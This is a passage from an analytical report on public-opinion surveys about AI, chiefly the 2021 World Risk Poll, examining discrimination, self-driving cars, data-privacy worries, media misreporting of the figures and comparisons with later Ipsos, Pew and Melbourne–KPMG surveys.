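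In 16 countries the pattern was much stronger, and people who had faced discrimination were at least ten points likelier to expect harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation draws attention to Norway, Denmark and Sweden, where the public as a whole was among the most hopeful in the world. In Norway and Denmark, 26% of people who had faced discrimination expected harm, against 14% or 15% of others. In Sweden it was 21% against 11%. The other 13 countries were Afghanistan, Ecuador, Israel, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Nicaragua, Peru, Slovakia, South Africa, Switzerland, Turkey and Vietnam. (The report's summary describes the 16 countries in terms of discrimination by religion instead of sex, but its main chapter and the survey questions both refer to sex.)

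Some of the 16 are probably due to chance. If 30% of people in every country expected harm whether or not they had faced discrimination, and a quarter of the 1,000 people in each sample had faced it, sampling error with a design effect of 1.5 would still produce a ten-point gap in about one of the 118 countries. If only a tenth had faced discrimination, sampling error would produce such a gap in about five. Sixteen is more than that, so the pattern is likely to be real in many of these countries, but the result for any one country is weak evidence.

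The Foundation's account of the Scandinavian results is less convincing. It suggests that people there may have become more aware of biased algorithms in 2019, when the Danish software developer David Hansson complained that his Apple credit card gave him 20 times his wife's credit limit. An investigation later cleared Apple and its partner Goldman Sachs of wrongdoing. But Hansson's complaint was about sex discrimination, and the Foundation's own analysis found that the gap in all three countries came more from people who had faced discrimination over race, nationality or skin colour. In Norway and Denmark, these groups were also slightly less likely to expect harm (26%) than people worldwide (28%).

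### Riding in a car with no driver

Interviewers also asked a more concrete question about whether people would feel safe being driven in a self-driving car if such cars arrived in the next few years. Worldwide, 27% said they would and 65% said they would not. Denmark had the highest share who would feel safe, at 45%, but even there more people said no than yes.

Countries rank very differently on how safe people would feel in a self-driving car than on optimism about AI in general. Lloyd's Register Foundation lists the United Arab Emirates, Afghanistan, Italy, Spain and Kyrgyzstan directly after Denmark for self-driving cars, and none of the five was among the ten most hopeful countries on AI. South Korea and Japan, the two most optimistic countries on AI, are not in the top ten for cars. In Afghanistan, 54% of men and 34% of women would feel safe in a self-driving car. The Foundation attributes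 this gap to norms that discourage Afghan women from driving alone, though the question was about being a passenger.

Internet access mattered more than education here too. Among people with at most primary education, 31% of those online and 21% of those offline would feel safe in the car. Among people with post-secondary education, the figures were 35% and 26%. Differences between countries may again explain part of this pattern.

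### Worry about personal data

Only people who had used the internet in the past 30 days answered the questions on personal data. Of these, 77% were very or somewhat worried that someone would steal their information, and 68% that their government would use it without permission. Lloyd's Register Foundation gives both 74% and 75% for worry about companies using it for marketing, presumably because of rounding.

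The poll put these questions only to internet users, which affects the regional results. In Central and Western Africa, 62% of users were very worried about theft, the highest share of any region, but only 27% of people there had been online, and they were probably richer and more urban than the rest of the population. Worry also tended to be higher in countries with a weaker rule of law, where victims may have less chance of redress.

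Among users who found it very difficult to get by on their income, 56% were very worried about theft, compared with 35% of those living comfortably. This is understandable, since a poor person whose identity is stolen can lose access to credit or benefits that they cannot do without. People who had faced discrimination were also more worried. The share who were very worried was 42% among people who had faced none, 46% among those who had faced one form, and 54% among those who had faced two or more. It was 64% among people who had faced discrimination and also found it very difficult to get by. Older people were less worried than younger ones, even though many online scams target them.

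Users who lacked confidence in their national government were more likely to be very worried that it would use their data. Worldwide, 43% of them were very worried, against 31% of those with confidence. The gap was wider in Hong Kong (52% against 10%) and the United States (46% against 17%). The Foundation links the US gap to partisan distrust, so the people who worry most there may change with the party in power.

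## How the figures have been used, and what newer surveys find

Most people who know the World Risk Poll's AI figures saw them in someone else's chart, news story or policy brief. Some writers reported the figures carefully, while others made the answers look newer than they are or mistook an expectation of harm for opposition to AI. Newer surveys use different questions, often with respondents who have better internet access, and in several countries their results are the opposite.

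### The AI Index and Our World in Data

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes a yearly collection of data about AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* charts the poll's worldwide AI results from 2021, the gap between men and women, the ratio of "mostly help" to "mostly harm" in each region, and the question on self-driving cars. The editors concluded that views of AI differ between countries and that men are more hopeful than women. The data support both claims. The regional ratios are less useful because they leave out people who took no side. Northern Africa's ratio of 0.7, for example, doesn't show that 44% of people there chose neither help nor harm.

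Later editions used other polls. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* used a 2023 survey by the French polling company Ipsos for its country comparisons, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* used Ipsos again for the global trend. The sources listed for the public opinion chapter in the *AI Index Report 2026* include Ipsos, Pew Research Center and a study by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, but not the World Risk Poll, probably because the poll had no new answers about AI by then. The editors had complained in 2023 that few surveys repeat the same questions about AI over long periods.

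Our World in Data (2023), a website that charts data on global problems, uses the poll's help-or-harm and self-driving car questions. Readers can compare answers by region, age, sex, education, income and employment. The site correctly labels the years as 2019 and 2021 and keeps a category for people with no opinion. But its summary of the help-or-harm question drops the words "in this country", and the chart list on its *GPU price performance* page gives the title as "Views about AI's impact on society in the next 20 years", so a question about the respondent's own country becomes one about society in general. Readers may also see a trend because the two years are shown together, even though the wording changed between them.

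Our World in Data (2026) uses two other surveys, both by YouGov, to track trends, and describes them as among the few sources that allow comparisons over time. The surveys ask about automation and robot intelligence twice a year, but only in the United States.

### Advice to governments in Southeast Asia

*AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, a University of Cambridge policy brief by Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest use of the figures in AI governance. They combined the 2021 answers with several indices of AI policy, consulted 23 people, and made recommendations to the ten or so governments of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They report that people in the region were less hopeful about AI than the world as a whole. More people expected harm than help in Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia, and the reverse was true in Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore.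 They conclude that policy should suit each country, which is sensible advice but hardly depends on the poll.

Their most ambitious claim is that people are more optimistic in countries with responsible AI governance and the capacity to carry it out. They base this on a positive correlation between the 2021 answers and scores from the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2024, and infer that governments build public trust through capacity and accountability. The data don't support that inference. Rich countries tend to have more capable regulators, wider internet access and people who are more hopeful about AI, so the correlation could exist even if regulation had no effect on opinion. Also, a policy adopted in 2023 cannot have reassured someone interviewed in 2021.

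Roupakia and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about the theft of their data were less optimistic about AI. This comparison between individuals is better evidence of a link, but it doesn't show that stronger data protection would make people more hopeful, because some people may worry more about everything. Other recommendations, such as banning social scoring and reporting the energy use of AI, have to rest on the brief's legal and policy analysis because interviewers never asked about either topic.

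Lloyd's Register Foundation funded this work under the "World Risk Poll into Action" programme. The project reached officials. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Exploring resilience through risk* (2025) describes a workshop in Jakarta held with Indonesia's Ministry of Industry and the UN's industrial development agency. The programme for the same group's *Policymaking for a more resilient world* lists two representatives of the ASEAN Secretariat on a panel.

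There is no good evidence that the AI results have changed a decision anywhere. Contact with officials is not enough to show influence on a decision. Stronger evidence would be a law, a budget or a minister's statement that gives the poll as a reason. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Policy dialogue highlights pathways to responsible AI and digital trade governance* (2025), an account of an event in London, mentions none of these. The Oxford Commission's analysis of the 2019 answers offered advice to governments, but it is not evidence that any government took it. An official may have read the figures and changed course without recording why.

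Before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the British government paid for new polling. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government body, had the polling company Deltapoll ask people in nine countries whether independent experts should test powerful AI. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. A government choosing a policy can use these answers more directly than people's forecasts of whether AI will help or harm.

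### How 2021 answers became news

Lloyd's Register Foundation's release "The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence" shows no publication date, so readers could easily mistake it for recent news. It most likely appeared in late November or early December 2022. eBlue Economy's *Understanding Risk Global Forum 2022* advertised a 29 November event with new findings on AI from the poll. On 7 December, the Foundation's *Scandinavians optimistic about artificial intelligence* (2022) called *A Digital World* the latest report from the poll. The Foundation's news list also places its stories about AI in Scandinavia, Eastern Africa and South Korea between the COP27 climate summit that November and its review of 2022.

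ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the findings began to go out of date almost as soon as the Foundation published them. In Ipsos's surveys, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in late 2021 to 52% in 2025. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 waves and have changed little since. But opinion in a single country can still move quickly. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of people in Australia who say AI's potential benefits outweigh its risks fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026.

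Many writers nevertheless presented the 2021 answers as new. New Electronics' *Survey finds vastly different views on AI* opens with "a new global survey" before naming the 2021 poll. The South African site IT-Online repeated the Foundation's release nearly word for word, including its false claim of "clear majorities" expecting harm. Both trade sites got their numbers from the release, since they print its figure of 43% for men who expected AI to help, while the AI Index and the Cambridge brief give 42%.

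In July 2023, well over a year after most of the interviews, Mr Branding's *This New Report Reveals the World's Divided Opinions on AI* (2023) said that countries "received points" for their view of AI. The points were presumably the ratios of help to harm in Visual Capitalist's *World Risk Poll*, an infographic that the Foundation had sponsored. The infographic made its age clear by naming the 2021 poll.

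The most serious error concerned Tanzania, where 62% of people expected AI to mostly harm the country. The Citizen's *62% of Tanzanians are against the use of Artificial Intelligence* reported this as opposition to the technology. Interviewers had asked for a forecast, and someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs may still want her children to learn to use it. The Foundation deserves some of the blame, because it said in its own headline that Eastern Africa was "not ready to accept" AI. The newspaper also gave the figure for Eastern Africa, 51%, as Tanzania's. David Thomas, the editor of *African Business*, reported the results better, giving the year of the survey and noting that Eastern Africa was the only region where more than half of people expected harm.

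The Cambridge researchers knew how old the answers were and gave the year in their chart notes, but their publicity was less careful. *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, November 2024) reported that 42% of men and 35% of women worldwide "believe" AI will mostly help, without giving a year. Its next paragraphs describe the poll's "2024 edition", so a reader would naturally assume the figures came from it, but that edition has no published AI question. In December 2025, Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy was still reporting in the present tense that only a third of Southeast Asians "believe" AI will mostly be a benefit. It also said that 86% of people in the region worry about data theft, although interviewers had asked only internet users that question.

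### Four surveys and four different questions

Three newer international surveys have largely replaced the poll's AI question. Ipsos runs its AI Monitor every year. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about AI in 25 countries in 2025. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people for Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

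| Survey | Interviews | Countries | Sample | Question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | 2021 | 121 | Probability samples, in person or by telephone | Will AI do more to help or to harm people in the respondent's country over 20 years? | 39% help, 28% harm |
| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | 47 | Online | Are people willing to trust AI systems? | 46% willing |
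| Pew Research Center | 2025 | 25 | Mainly probability samples | Do people trust the EU, the US and China to regulate AI? (one of several) | Median of 53% trust the EU, 37% the US, 27% China |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 2026 | 32 | Mainly online | Do AI products and services make people excited? Do they make people nervous? | 50% nervous, and about as many excited |

These percentages can't be read as a trend over time, because the surveys differ in how they record mixed feelings. Ipsos reports that many people are both excited and nervous about AI. In Pew's 2022 survey of Americans, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% were equally concerned and excited. The World Risk Poll had no answer option for people who were equally concerned and excited.

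Even within one survey, different questions can suggest opposite trends. In Ipsos's results, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 52% in late 2021 to 59% in 2025, but nervousness rose by more over the same period. A writer could therefore cite Ipsos to show either that the world has warmed to AI or that it has grown afraid. The Melbourne and KPMG study was similarly split, with 83% of respondents expecting a wide range of benefits from AI and 58% viewing it as untrustworthy, according to BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*. CSR Egypt adds that people had become less trusting since an earlier 17-country study conducted before ChatGPT's release.

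Questions about particular dangers produce even higher figures. In November 2026, Ipsos (2026) reported that 66% of people across 30 countries believed an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity. That is far above the 28% who said in 2021 that they expected AI to mostly harm their country, but someone can think a catastrophe is possible and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

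The three surveys also calculate their global figures differently. The World Risk Poll weights countries by population, so China has a large effect on the total. Ipsos weights its 32 countries equally, so China counts for 1/32 of the average. Pew reports the median across countries. Even if all three had asked the same people the same question, their global percentages would differ.

### Which patterns hold up

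Ipsos asked its questions in late 2021, close to the time of the World Risk Poll's interviews. Stanford HAI labels the Ipsos results 2022, the year they were published. The two surveys can be compared because little happened between them, and both came before ChatGPT's release.

| Country | World Risk Poll, 2021: help / harm | Ipsos, late 2021: more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos, late 2021: nervous |
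|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56% / 13% | 78% | 30% |
| South Korea | 70% / 15% | 62% | 32% |
| Japan | 62% / 13% | 42% | 20% |
| United States | 32% / 34% | 35% | 52% |
| Malaysia | More harm than help | 65% | 48% |

Both surveys found optimism in China and South Korea, but their results for Japan differ. Japan was the second most hopeful country in the World Risk Poll, yet in the Ipsos survey fewer Japanese people than average saw more benefits than drawbacks. They were also the least nervous of the 28 countries. Perhaps many Japanese people are neither enthusiastic about AI nor afraid of it, and choose "mostly help" when the main alternative is "mostly harm". The lack of fear seems to have lasted. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) reports that 47% were excited and 31% anxious in 2026.

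American wariness is the most consistent pattern across the surveys. In the late 2021 survey, the United States had the fourth-lowest share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks. In 2026, 65% of North Americans were nervous about AI products and 29% were excited (Ipsos, 2026). Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's comparison. But how unusual Americans look depends on which countries a survey includes. In the World Risk Poll, they were less hopeful than most Europeans but more hopeful than people in much of Africa. The Ipsos survey included almost no African countries, so Americans ranked near the bottom.

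Surveys give conflicting results for Malaysia. The Cambridge brief, using the World Risk Poll, counts it among the countries with more concern than optimism, while in the Ipsos survey 65% of Malaysians saw more benefits than drawbacks. The Malay Mail (2026) puts the latest Ipsos figure at 70%, a rise of five points. Comparing that figure with the 2021 World Risk Poll would overstate how much Malaysian opinion has changed, because the two surveys already differed when the Ipsos figure was 65%.

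The results also conflict for whole regions. In the World Risk Poll, people in Northern and Western Europe were much more hopeful than Latin Americans. Ipsos found the reverse in the same period, with 70% of Peruvians and 65% of Mexicans seeing more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% of Swedes and 37% of Germans. Sweden and Germany had been among the ten most hopeful countries in the World Risk Poll.

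The question and the sample could each account for part of this. Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with a statement about products they may already use, which is quite different from judging what thinking machines will do to their country by 2041. Its online respondents in Peru are also probably more urban and better educated than Peruvians in general. This matters less in Sweden, where nearly everyone is online. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. Separating these effects would require putting both questions to the same representative sample.

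### The people online surveys miss

The 2021 poll found the most pessimism in Eastern Africa, a region the newer surveys barely cover. The Melbourne and KPMG study covers three African countries: Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. South Africa was the only African country in Ipsos's 2025 AI Monitor. The Public First poll that GZERO Media reported in 2026 included Nigeria but no country in Eastern Africa. Pew's 2025 survey included Kenya but did not ask people to choose between help and harm. None of these surveys covers Tanzania or Uganda, where most people expected harm in 2021.

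Online surveys that reach poorer countries often report the opposite of the 2021 poll, in which more people in Central and Western Africa expected AI to harm than to help. BusinessWorld says that three in five people in emerging economies trust AI, a higher share than in advanced economies. According to Stanford HAI, over 80% of the Nigerian employees in the Melbourne and KPMG study regularly used AI at work. In another survey, more than 60% of Nigerians expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates.

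Both results could be accurate for the people each survey reached. In Central and Western Africa, 27% of people were online in 2021. If a country had the same share online, and 60% of people online and 25% of people offline expected AI to help (both opinion figures are invented), a perfect online survey would report 60%. The figure for the whole population would be 0.27 × 60 + 0.73 × 25, or about 34%. An online survey could therefore find a hopeful majority in a country where most people are not hopeful.

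Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. The researchers in Melbourne reply that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. This partly answers the concern, but a statistical control can only adjust for differences among people who took the survey, so it cannot supply the views of people who have never been online. Data on AI use suggest that this omission matters. Employees in emerging economies report using AI at work more than employees in rich countries do, but Stanford HAI notes that AI use across whole populations is higher in richer countries.
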